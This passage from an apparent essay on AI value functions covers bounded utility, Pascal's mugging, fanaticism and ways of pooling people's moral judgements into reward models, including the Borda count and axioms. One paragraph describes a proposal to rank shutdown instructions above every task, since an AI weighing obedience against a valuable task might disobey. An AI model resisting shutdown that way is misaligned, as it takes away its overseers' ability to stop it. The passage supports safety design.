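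Such a ranking violates continuity, one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem. If sparing a million people a headache is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than causing a death, continuity requires that some small enough chance of causing the death be worth taking to spare the headaches. A lexical system that compares expected deaths would never take that chance. In practice, almost every action slightly changes the chance that somebody dies, so two options hardly ever have exactly equal expected deaths, and the headaches hardly ever affect the system's choice. For example, it would refuse to send a van of painkillers to a million people because the drive might cause a fatal crash.

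Treating small differences as ties fixes this problem but brings back the cycles. Suppose the system ignores differences of up to 0.1 expected deaths. Plan A has no expected deaths and cures no headaches. Plan B has 0.06 expected deaths and cures a million headaches, and plan C has 0.12 and cures two million. The system ranks B above A and C above B, because each step adds only 0.06 expected deaths and cures a million more headaches. But it ranks A above C, because the difference between them is 0.12, which exceeds the threshold.

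Lexical priority works better when the first consideration is a yes-or-no question. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose it for shutdown instructions. An AI that weighs obedience against its task on one finite scale will disobey if the task is valuable enough. They therefore rank the shutdown instruction above every other task, in effect making it infinitely more important. A system either complies with such an instruction or does not, so its options often tie on compliance, and its other values can guide it whenever nobody has told it to stop.

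## Bounded utility, risk and tiny probabilities

A system with a lexical ranking gives up almost anything to reduce a tiny risk of death. An unbounded value function has a similar weakness, because a large enough benefit outweighs any certain good, however unlikely the benefit. Mathematicians and economists have proposed limits on utility mainly for this reason, which is unrelated to how people feel about large numbers of victims.

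### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize was originally money, but suppose it is lives, and the game saves 2^*n* people if heads first comes up on toss *n*. The expected number of survivors is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite total. A system with a linear value function would therefore give up the certain rescue of a billion people to play the game once, although it would have a seven in eight chance of saving eight people or fewer.

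Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of money grows with its logarithm, which makes the game worth a finite amount. Valuing lives by the square root of the number saved also gives a finite amount, and makes the game about as good as saving six people for certain. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that larger prizes make the expected value infinite again, as Karl Menger had observed by 1934. If the game saves 4^*n* people, the square root of each prize is 2^*n* and the expected value is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. With the logarithm, the prizes must grow much faster to have this effect, but for any function without a ceiling, some series of prizes has infinite expected value.

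If value has a ceiling of 1, no game can have an expected value above 1. The function 1 − e^(−*N*/*K*) with *K* = 10 billion makes the original game about as good as saving 33 people for certain.

The infinite total also leads to strange preferences. Suppose there are two separate games, A and B. Every possible result of B saves a finite number of people, so after seeing the result, a system with a linear value function would rather have played A. Yet the two games are equally good before anyone tosses a coin.

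### Pascal's mugging

A single promise can cause the same problem. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a short dialogue from 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the mugger will almost certainly not deliver it, but the reward is so large that its expected value exceeds that of the money.

Suppose a stranger contacts the rescue system as its boats leave for the village. He claims to have magic powers and promises to save *V* people elsewhere if the boats stay in harbour. The system assigns his claim a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If its value function is linear, his promise outweighs the 100 villagers once *V* exceeds 10²². That is more than a trillion times the world's population, but he can name any number he likes. A square-root value function only raises this threshold to 10⁴².

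One can reply that larger promises deserve less belief. For this to protect the system, the credibility of the stranger's promise must fall at least as fast as the number of lives grows, however large that number gets. A promise of 10³⁰ lives must be at least a hundred million times less credible than a promise of 10²². Some drop is reasonable, but it is hard to see why it should always be large enough.

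More realistic decisions have the same structure. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives the example of money that could either prevent thousands of cases of malaria or very slightly reduce the risk of an extreme catastrophe. If the future could contain enough people, a linear value function ranks the second use higher even when the reduction in risk is tiny.

### An agent that considers every possibility

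The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that credibility cannot always fall fast enough for a certain kind of ideal agent. The agent acts, receives perceptions in return, and is unsure what environment it is in. De Blanc makes three main assumptions:

1. The agent gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and a program can calculate a lower bound for each of these probabilities.
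2. The agent's utility depends only on its perceptions.
3. Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find finite sequences of perceptions that guarantee as much utility as one likes.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, and a program can find arbitrarily bad sequences, expected utility is always undefined. The agent therefore cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

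The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce extremely large numbers. The largest number that any of the first *n* programs in a list produces before stopping exceeds any function that a computer can calculate, for infinitely many values of *n*. The lower bounds on the probabilities shrink only at a rate that a computer can calculate, for instance by half with each program. De Blanc constructs environments whose utilities are at least as large as these numbers. For infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1, so the sum does not converge, much as in the St Petersburg game.

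The result does not depend on linearity, so taking the square root or logarithm of the relevant quantity would not avoid it. In a related setting, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The second assumption does not fit a well-designed rescue system, which should value people's survival rather than camera images of survivors. De Blanc calls it perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that people care only about how they perceive their families. One could also avoid the result by using a utility function that no program can calculate, or by considering fewer environments, as every real system does. But he suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

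A ceiling on utility does not guarantee that a best policy exists. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, with utility functions other than a sum of rewards. In one example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action at time *t*. Its utility never exceeds 1, but it always does better by waiting one more step, and if it waits for ever it gets nothing. To rule this out, they require that events far enough in the future make only a small difference to utility. When the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, any utility function that meets this requirement is also bounded.

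### How high the ceiling needs to be

With the function 1 − e^(−*N*/*K*), a promise with probability *p* of being kept is never worth more than *p*, whatever the stranger offers. Saving one person for certain is worth almost exactly 1/*K*. So if *K* is 10 billion, a promise with less than about a one in ten billion chance of being kept never outweighs saving one person for certain.

| *K* | Probability below which no promise outweighs one life | Probability below which no promise outweighs 100 lives | Value of saving 10,000 relative to 100 |
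|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 times |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 times |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 99.99995 times |

With *K* at 10 billion, the function is almost linear for any ordinary disaster. Even saving a billion people has a value of 0.095, where a straight line with the same initial slope would give 0.1. So the need to protect a system from the stranger is very little reason to use a value function that flattens at 100 or 1,000 victims. Someone who takes people's flat judgements as evidence of a ceiling needs another argument for putting it so low.

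A low ceiling also rules out gambles that most people would want a system to take. With *K* = 1,000, the system would save the 100 villagers for certain rather than take a 9 per cent chance of saving everyone on Earth.

The stranger can still succeed if the system gives his promise a high enough probability. With the highest ceiling in the table and a probability of one in a billion, a sufficiently large promise outweighs up to ten lives. He could also threaten to kill people rather than promise to save them, so harms would need a limit as well. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on harm, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

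### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty goes beyond expected utility. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

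Any way of ranking such prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- If it is reckless, then for any certain good and any tiny probability, some finite prize makes the long shot better than the certain good.
- If it is timid, some slight drop in the probability of a prize matters more than any increase in the prize's size.
- If it is intransitive, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

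For someone who maximises expected value, recklessness is the same as having no upper limit on value, and timidity is the same as having one. Suppose a person values *y* years of life at 1 − e^(−*y*/*K*), with *K* at 10 billion. This person accepts the first 11 trades and then has a 98.9 per cent chance of 100 billion years. The person refuses the next trade, which offers a trillion years, because the extra years would add less than 0.0001 to the value of winning and the extra risk would subtract about 0.001. The person would refuse that risk however many years the trade offered.

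Timidity looks worse in Beckstead and Thomas's second sequence than in the first, where stopping after 11 trades may seem wise. A raffle ticket has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. Engineers can change the machine so that it saves 10,000, but then it fails one time in a hundred and saves only 999. Another change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it fails. Each change seems an obvious improvement, so the final machine should be better than the original.

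On a timid view, one of these changes can make things worse. With *K* = 200, the second change does so, because 10,000 lives are already so close to the ceiling that another 90,000 count for less than the one life at risk. With *K* at 10 billion, the tenth change does so, when a trillion lives are already at stake. With a high ceiling, the problem therefore arises only in cases far larger than any disaster on Earth.

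A ceiling on utility also causes problems when all the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years already bring utility close enough to the ceiling, someone would refuse to increase them to 10⁸⁰ years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails. The right choice can also depend on how many people are flourishing in distant galaxies, as it can with a single tally for the whole world.

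Recklessness has its own problems. An infinite prize is better than any finite one, so a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value until they were completely certain that it would fail.

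Designers who are unsure whether value is linear or bounded cannot easily compromise between the two. Harsanyi's theorem, applied to theories instead of people, suggests using a weighted sum of both functions. That sum has no upper bound even if the linear function has a weight of only 1 per cent, so the system is still reckless.

### Arguments for and against long shots

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He gives little weight to our discomfort with it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. People who reject the stranger's promise may therefore be insensitive to probabilities, just as they are to numbers of victims.

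Wilkinson's most striking argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know little. Suppose someone denies that a particular long shot is better than a safe option, and is also unsure how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was. With a wide enough spread of very good and very bad possibilities, adding the value of those past lives to both options gives the long shot at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total value, and a higher chance of reaching some totals. The long shot should then be the better choice. But if archaeologists discovered what had happened in the Indus Valley, the person would go back to denying that the long shot was better, whatever the archaeologists had found. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to hold a view that one knows any answer would overturn.

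Russell shows that the argument's premises contradict one another, because fanaticism leads to the same irrationality. A fanatic must accept that some version of the St Petersburg game is better than each of its own possible results. If there are two such games and the second has slightly larger prizes, the second is better before anyone plays. But as soon as the fanatic learns its result, whatever it is, the first game looks at least as good. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies that the premises of this kind of argument can still be defended.

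Russell also questions whether distant events must be irrelevant to what we should do here. Let *W* be the St Petersburg game for lives. Two other games, *X* and *Y*, depend on *W* and an extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, *X* saves one person and *Y* saves twice as many people as *W*, minus one. If it lands tails, the results of *X* and *Y* are swapped. The table shows the results when *W* saves two or four people.

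| Number saved | Heads, *W* = 2 | Heads, *W* = 4 | Tails, *W* = 2 | Tails, *W* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X*, nearby | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| *Y*, in a distant galaxy | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* and *Y* together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| *W* in both places | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

*X* has a 1/2 chance of saving one person, a 1/4 chance of saving three and a 1/8 chance of saving seven. At each probability, *X* saves one fewer person than *W*, so *W* is better than *X*, and by the same reasoning better than *Y*. If distant events never mattered, *W* in both places would have to be better than *X* here and *Y* far away. But the two combinations always save the same number of people. No view that counts only the number of lives can therefore completely avoid depending on distant events, so this dependence is a weaker objection to a ceiling than it first appears.

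### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Designers could keep value linear and have the system ignore very unlikely outcomes. In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of the idea.

In its simplest form, the rule depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 50 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people can be divided into countless specific possibilities, such as saving them in a particular order at particular times, each of which may fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking each option's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties.

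Even the repaired rule lets tiny differences in probability near the threshold decide the choice. If the threshold is one in a million, the system prefers saving one person with a probability just above that to saving everyone on Earth with a probability just below it.

Ignoring small risks is also dangerous for a system that makes many decisions. Suppose it makes ten million decisions a year, and a careless choice in any one of them creates a one in two million risk of an accident that kills 100 people. If the system ignores these risks and chooses carelessly every time, it will cause on average five accidents and 500 deaths a year.

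### One choice or a whole policy

The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises a similar problem for ordinary probabilities. In her example, an artificial rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma thinks that someone who faced this choice once could reasonably prefer the certain rescue.

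A square-root value function also ranks the certain rescue of one person above a 50 per cent chance of saving three, because the first is worth 1 and the second 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87. But the centre's designers are deciding how it will act every time such a choice comes up. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the gambles save fewer people than the certain rescues at less than 0.5 per cent, and an exact calculation gives about 0.04 per cent.

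Over 1,000 independent cases, the certain rescues save 1,000 people. The gambles save about 1,500, with a standard deviation of 47, so there is practically no chance that they will do worse. A designer who used the square root for each case would choose the certain rescues and save about 500 fewer people, even though the gambles carry almost no risk in total.

The square root's answer also depends on which rescues share a tally. If just two cases share one, it favours the gambles, because two certain rescues are worth √2, or 1.41, while two gambles have an expected value of

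½ × √3 + ¼ × √6 ≈ 1.48.

Thoma leaves open whether designers should judge single choices or whole policies, and thinks the answer may depend on the context. If a nursing robot acts for one patient, it may be right to follow her own caution, since good results for other patients do not compensate her for a bad one. The case for caution is weaker in a public rescue service. If each person is equally likely to be any of the four people whom the centre could save, the cautious policy gives everyone a 25 per cent chance of survival instead of 37.5 per cent. It is therefore worse for everyone, as in the earlier example of 100 people at risk.

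Repetition does not justify accepting the stranger's promise in the same way. A system that gave up 100 lives for a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, and did so a million times, would lose 100 million people and still have only a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of receiving anything. Averages reliably predict what a policy will achieve only if the system makes enough choices for unlikely successes to occur.

### Correlated risks

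Thoma's figures are for independent cases. But copies of an AI system may share a faulty forecast or a software error, so many of their gambles may fail together. If *ρ* is the correlation between the results of any two gambles, the standard deviation of the total over 1,000 cases is 1.5 × √(1,000 + 999,000*ρ*).

| Correlation | Average number saved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 47 |
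| 0.01 | 1,500 | 157 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 476 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread. At 0.1, the 1,000 certain rescues are only about one standard deviation below the gambles' average, so the gambles have a real chance of saving fewer people. At 1, the policy is a single gamble that saves either 3,000 people or nobody, and making more choices of the same kind doesn't reduce the risk.

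The linear function still ranks the gambles higher in every row, because correlation does not change the average. Designers who want to avoid a year in which nobody survives can add a separate rule against that risk. With perfectly correlated gambles, for example, the centre could choose the certain rescue in half the cases. The centre would then save at least 500 people, and 1,250 on average.

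## Combining the judgements of many people

A system needs one value function, but the judges who supply the data will disagree about it. Suppose three judges say how many broken limbs would be as bad as one death. The first says 100, the second says 10,000, and the third says that no number would be enough. These answers have no mean, because the third is not a number. If the designer treats it as infinity, the mean is infinite too, so the third judge alone determines the result. The median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked, is 10,000.

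The designer could instead ask what fraction of a death one broken limb amounts to. The same judges would then answer 0.01, 0.0001 and 0. The mean is about 0.0034, which makes one death as bad as about 297 broken limbs. Reversing the question changes the mean from infinity to 297, although the judges' views are the same. The median gives 10,000 limbs either way.

### Averaging exchange rates

Even when every answer is finite, taking the mean can give contradictory results. Suppose one judge thinks losing a hand is 10 times as bad as losing an eye, and another thinks it is a tenth as bad. The mean of 10 and 1/10 is 5.05, so losing a hand seems about five times as bad as losing an eye. But if the designer asks how bad losing an eye is relative to losing a hand, the answers are 1/10 and 10, so losing an eye seems about five times as bad as losing a hand.

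The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. For two numbers it is the square root of their product, which is √(10 × 1/10) = 1 in both directions. It can also combine value functions. If one judge values rescues at *N* and another at √*N*, the geometric mean is *N*^0.75, whose elasticity is halfway between theirs. However, the geometric mean is infinite if even one judge says that no number of limbs is enough.

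The median copes with that judge, but it can produce inconsistent rates when there are three harms to compare.

| | Broken limbs per death | Headaches per broken limb | Headaches per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Judge 2 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Judge 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Median | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Although each judge is consistent, the median exchange rates conflict. At the median, a death is as bad as 100 broken limbs and a broken limb is as bad as 100 headaches. Together these rates imply that a death is as bad as 10,000 headaches, but the median for that comparison is 1,000. A designer who uses medians has to choose two of the three rates and calculate the third from them.

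### Adding up value functions

Another approach is to add the judges' value functions. If one judge values saving *N* lives at *N* and another at √*N*, they have equal influence when one life is at stake, but at 10,000 lives the linear judge contributes 10,000 to the total and the other judge 100. Even with 99 square-root judges and only one linear judge, the linear judge supplies just over half of the total value at 10,000 lives and 91 per cent at a million.

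Choices do not fix a unit of value, so the designer could just as well multiply the square-root judges' values by 1,000, which would give those judges almost all the influence.

Designers often rescale each judge's values so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The result then depends on which options are available. In this version of the flood, the town operation has a 7 per cent chance of success, and the system may also have a one in a million chance of saving 5 billion people.

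| Option | Linear judge | Square-root judge | Rescaled total without the long shot | Rescaled total with the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Village: 100 people for certain | 100 | 10 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Town: 7% chance of 10,000 people | 700 | 7 | 1.70 | 0.84 |
| Long shot | 5,000 | 0.07 | – | 1.01 |

Adding the long shot as an option makes the system send the boats to the village instead of the town. The long shot itself is not chosen, but it stretches the linear judge's scale so much that the difference between the village and the town almost disappears.

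A designer can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale, for instance at 0 for saving nobody and 1 for saving 8 billion people. But then the linear judge gives the village a value of about 0.00000001 and the square-root judge gives it about 0.0001, so the square-root judge has nearly 9,000 times as much influence over the village's total value. If saving one person scores 1 instead, the linear judge has much more influence in large disasters. The choice of reference point determines whose opinion counts most, and a neutral one is hard to find.

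### A curve that no judge holds

Pooled approval can also rise smoothly with the number of people saved when each judge applies a simple threshold. Suppose engineers can protect a town by diverting a flood on to a farm, where it will kill one person. Each judge approves if the number of people saved reaches that judge's threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000,000, each tenfold increase within that range adds 20 percentage points to the share of judges who approve, from 20 per cent at 100 people saved to 40 per cent at 1,000 and 60 per cent at 10,000.

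These percentages could arise even if every judge valued lives linearly and the judges differed only in how strongly they object to killing the farmer. A researcher who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that people value lives logarithmically. The slope measures how widely the judges' thresholds are spread. If most thresholds were close to 1,000, approval would rise steeply there and hardly at all elsewhere.

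Researchers can tell these explanations apart by asking each judge about several numbers of victims. A judge with a firm threshold will switch from disapproval to approval once, while a judge whose approval depends on a gradual curve and random error will give inconsistent answers over a range of numbers.

### Voting with the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, the self-driving car website mentioned earlier, has supplied data for a working system that combines many people's judgements. In each session, a visitor faces 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups. The groups are drawn from 20 types of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete and a dog. The dilemmas also vary whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Some dilemmas isolate one difference, such as men against women, and others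 mix the characters at random.

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the main results in 2018. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the groups contained only a handful of characters, so the dilemmas did not test whether people think 10,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 100.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people to build a system that could decide such dilemmas. It works in three steps after the data collection:

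1. It estimates a set of weights for each person from that person's choices. The weights apply to 23 features, including the number of each type of character and the total number of characters.
2. It averages the weights over all 1.3 million people.
3. When a new dilemma arises, it adds up the weighted features of each option and picks the option with the highest total.

Averaging the models in advance saves time, since a car in an emergency cannot run all 1.3 million of them. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that many common voting rules would accept the option that the averaged model rates highest. The choice of rule can still matter for the original voters, because the theorem applies after a single model has replaced them.

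To check how much averaging changed the decisions, the researchers compared the averaged model's choices in 3,000 test dilemmas with the result of a vote among people's individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. The vote also relied on estimated weights, so these figures do not measure agreement with what people would choose themselves.

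Each person made only about 14 choices, too few to determine 23 weights accurately. The method also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because the model assumes that everyone's random errors are the same size. It therefore fits larger weights to people who choose more consistently, and these count for more in the average. Like the 2018 model of Moral Machine choices, the system simply assumes that value is linear in the number of each character.

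In a separate project, the same approach helped 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. This seems a better basis for a disaster-rescue system than a short online quiz, although a few dozen people can't represent everyone a disaster might affect.

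Noothigattu and colleagues warn against a mistake in related work on kidney donation, which used the probability that people prefer a patient as a measure of that patient's value. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. For the same reason, if 90 per cent of people vote to save the town rather than the village, a designer cannot infer that saving the town is nine times as good.

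*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes the more basic objection that the Moral Machine was meant to describe people's preferences, but some of its creators then proposed using it to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose and argue that combining people's opinions is a workable substitute when nobody can agree on the correct principles. They would like later versions to add legal or ethical principles where these exist. A designer could then add a rule that equal lives count equally and leave only the remaining questions to a vote.

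### Why pooled comparisons give a Borda count

Developers of language models usually train one reward model on everybody's comparisons instead of a separate model for each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that this ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average share of the vote in comparisons with the other options.

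The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs that the developer draws uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any option. The developer fits the model with the Bradley–Terry formula, plus a penalty that stops the scores from growing without limit. If we ignore the penalty, the best-fitting scores predict the same average winning rate for each option as in the data. An option's predicted winning rate rises with its score, so the options with the highest Borda counts also get the highest scores.

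The Borda count can reject an option that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank the town first, the village second, and a worse village plan that saves only 90 people third. If the other 40 per cent rank the village first, the worse village plan second and the town third, the village wins the Borda count.

| Plan | Votes against the town | Votes against the village | Votes against the worse village plan | Average |
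|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Village | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Worse village plan | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model therefore scores the village highest. If the developer had left out the worse village plan, which nobody ranks first, the town would have won by 60 to 40. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work on weighting comparisons differently so that near-copies of an option do not affect the result in this way.

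The judges who favour the town could also change the result by lying. If they all claimed to prefer the worse village plan to the better one, the village's average would fall to 40 per cent and the town would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have a similar incentive to lie whenever they want to influence the final model.

The Borda count also discards information about how steeply value rises with numbers. When judges make no errors, each judge adds the option's percentile in their ranking to its count. Linear and square-root judges both rank larger rescues above smaller ones, so a given rescue gets the same percentile from both. If the training examples are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000 lives, saving 10,000 people has twice the Borda count of saving 100. If they are spread evenly on an ordinary scale, it has about a hundred times the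 count. This difference comes entirely from the choice of examples, whatever the judges' values.

The scores have the same order as the Borda counts, but their spacing can differ. This order need not match the order of average utilities. It matches if the judges' differences from the average have the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. Linear and square-root judges do not meet this condition, because they disagree more as the number of victims grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from error-free comparisons alone, because such comparisons do not show how strongly anyone prefers an option.

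They propose predicting a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. In one test, they used a set of responses that annotators had compared for helpfulness, a set compared for harmlessness, and a combined set. The content of the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the combined data. The lower figure revealed the conflict between the two standards, even though the model was not given labels showing which standard each comparison used. For rescues, a wide range of scores could help designers identify cases where judges disagree, though it would not show who is right.

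### Axioms for reward models

Social choice theorists evaluate voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality requires the model to rank A above B if every voter does.
- Pairwise majority consistency applies when some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. If the model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

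The paper considers linear reward models, which score an option by adding up its weighted features, and assumes that each voter's full ranking also comes from such weights. Under these assumptions, fitting with the Bradley–Terry formula can violate both axioms, as can any method that minimises a convex measure of error, apart from a few trivial cases.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Four rescue plans differ in how many army units and medical teams they use.

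| Plan | Army units | Medical teams |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.99 | 1.005 |

Seventy per cent of voters give an army unit a weight of 1 and a medical team a weight of 3. The rest give an army unit a weight of −1 and ignore the medical teams. Everyone prefers D to C, the first group because it has more medical help and the second because it relies less on the army. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives army units a weight of about 0.42 and medical teams about 0.23, which ranks C above D. The large disagreements about A, B and C mostly determine the weights, and ranking two nearly identical plans in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

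A model that can give any score to any option avoids this mistake, because a plan that everyone prefers always has the higher Borda count. But the model can still violate majority consistency, as in the example with the two village plans.

Ge and colleagues design a rule that satisfies both axioms. It counts how many other options each option beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the option with the most wins among those that a linear model could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority preference on every pair of options, which developers would have to estimate. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm for linear models that produces fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit on artificial and real data.

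Both axioms concern only the order of the options. A reward model can satisfy them whether it rates saving 10,000 people as 100 times or only 1.01 times as good as saving 100, so they don't correct a weak response to numbers.

### Distance from the best average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a method can lose by learning from comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

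They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the utility gap multiplied by *β*. With *β* = 5, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose 19 per cent of users value the town at 1 and the village at 0, while 81 per cent value the village at 0.1 and the town at 0. Because the larger group cares little, it picks the village only 62 per cent of the time. Users overall still pick the village in 50.5 per cent of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.081, less than half the town's 0.19.

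If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)),

which is about 2.5 when *β* is 5 and 1.08 when it is 1. Random errors help here. When users often err, the frequency of their choices is nearly proportional to the gap in utility, so people with strong preferences have more effect on the pooled result. When users almost never err, a strong preference looks the same as a mild one.

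The standard method can do worse than this limit. If the trained model is free to choose any option, the method's distortion is at least about *β* when *β* is large, and at most on the order of *β*². In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the one they started with. The distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*, and it is unbounded for some ways of selecting pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of options that no other mixture beats on average, keeps the distortion near *β*/2 in both settings.

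These are worst cases, and an ordinary group of users may lose much less. The assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1 also excludes a judge who values saving more lives without limit. To include one, the designer would have to choose a largest possible rescue and rescale the judge's values to fit, which brings back the problem of the reference point.

### Compromises that people endorse

People could also be asked directly how to resolve disagreements. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether US adults favoured compromises with the largest sum of benefits or the largest product of benefits, called the Nash product. Participants chose the best compromise among three proposals that affected three equally large groups. The proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or medical costs, or added years of life.

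For example, benefits of 101, 101 and 1 add up to 203, while benefits of 51, 51 and 51 add up to 153. But the product of the equal benefits is 132,651, about 13 times that of the unequal ones. When the two rules disagreed, 54 per cent of answers matched the product and 17 per cent matched the sum. When participants had charts to help them compare the proposals, between 67 and 76 per cent of answers matched the product, even with a chart that displayed the sums as areas. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that considers only the worst-off group.

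An advantage of using the Nash product to combine judges' value functions is that the ranking of options doesn't depend on the functions' units. Multiplying one judge's values by 1,000 multiplies every option's product by 1,000. In the example with the long shot, the village scores 100 × 10 = 1,000, the town 700 × 7 = 4,900 and the long shot about 354, so the system chooses the town whether or not the long shot is available.

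However, the product depends on where each judge's scale has its zero. If one judge values an option at zero, its product is zero, no matter how much everyone else likes it. Moore and colleagues avoided this by using only benefits of at least 1.

Their participants were also dividing benefits between groups, not settling a dispute between moral views. Maximising the product of the groups' benefits is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so the results show that people dislike very unequal shares. Every group was the same size, so the experiment did not test whether people want the number of victims to count logarithmically.

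### Answers that change over time

Combining people's moral judgements assumes that each person would give much the same answers a week later. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants sometimes changed their answers to the same question, more often when they found the decision difficult.

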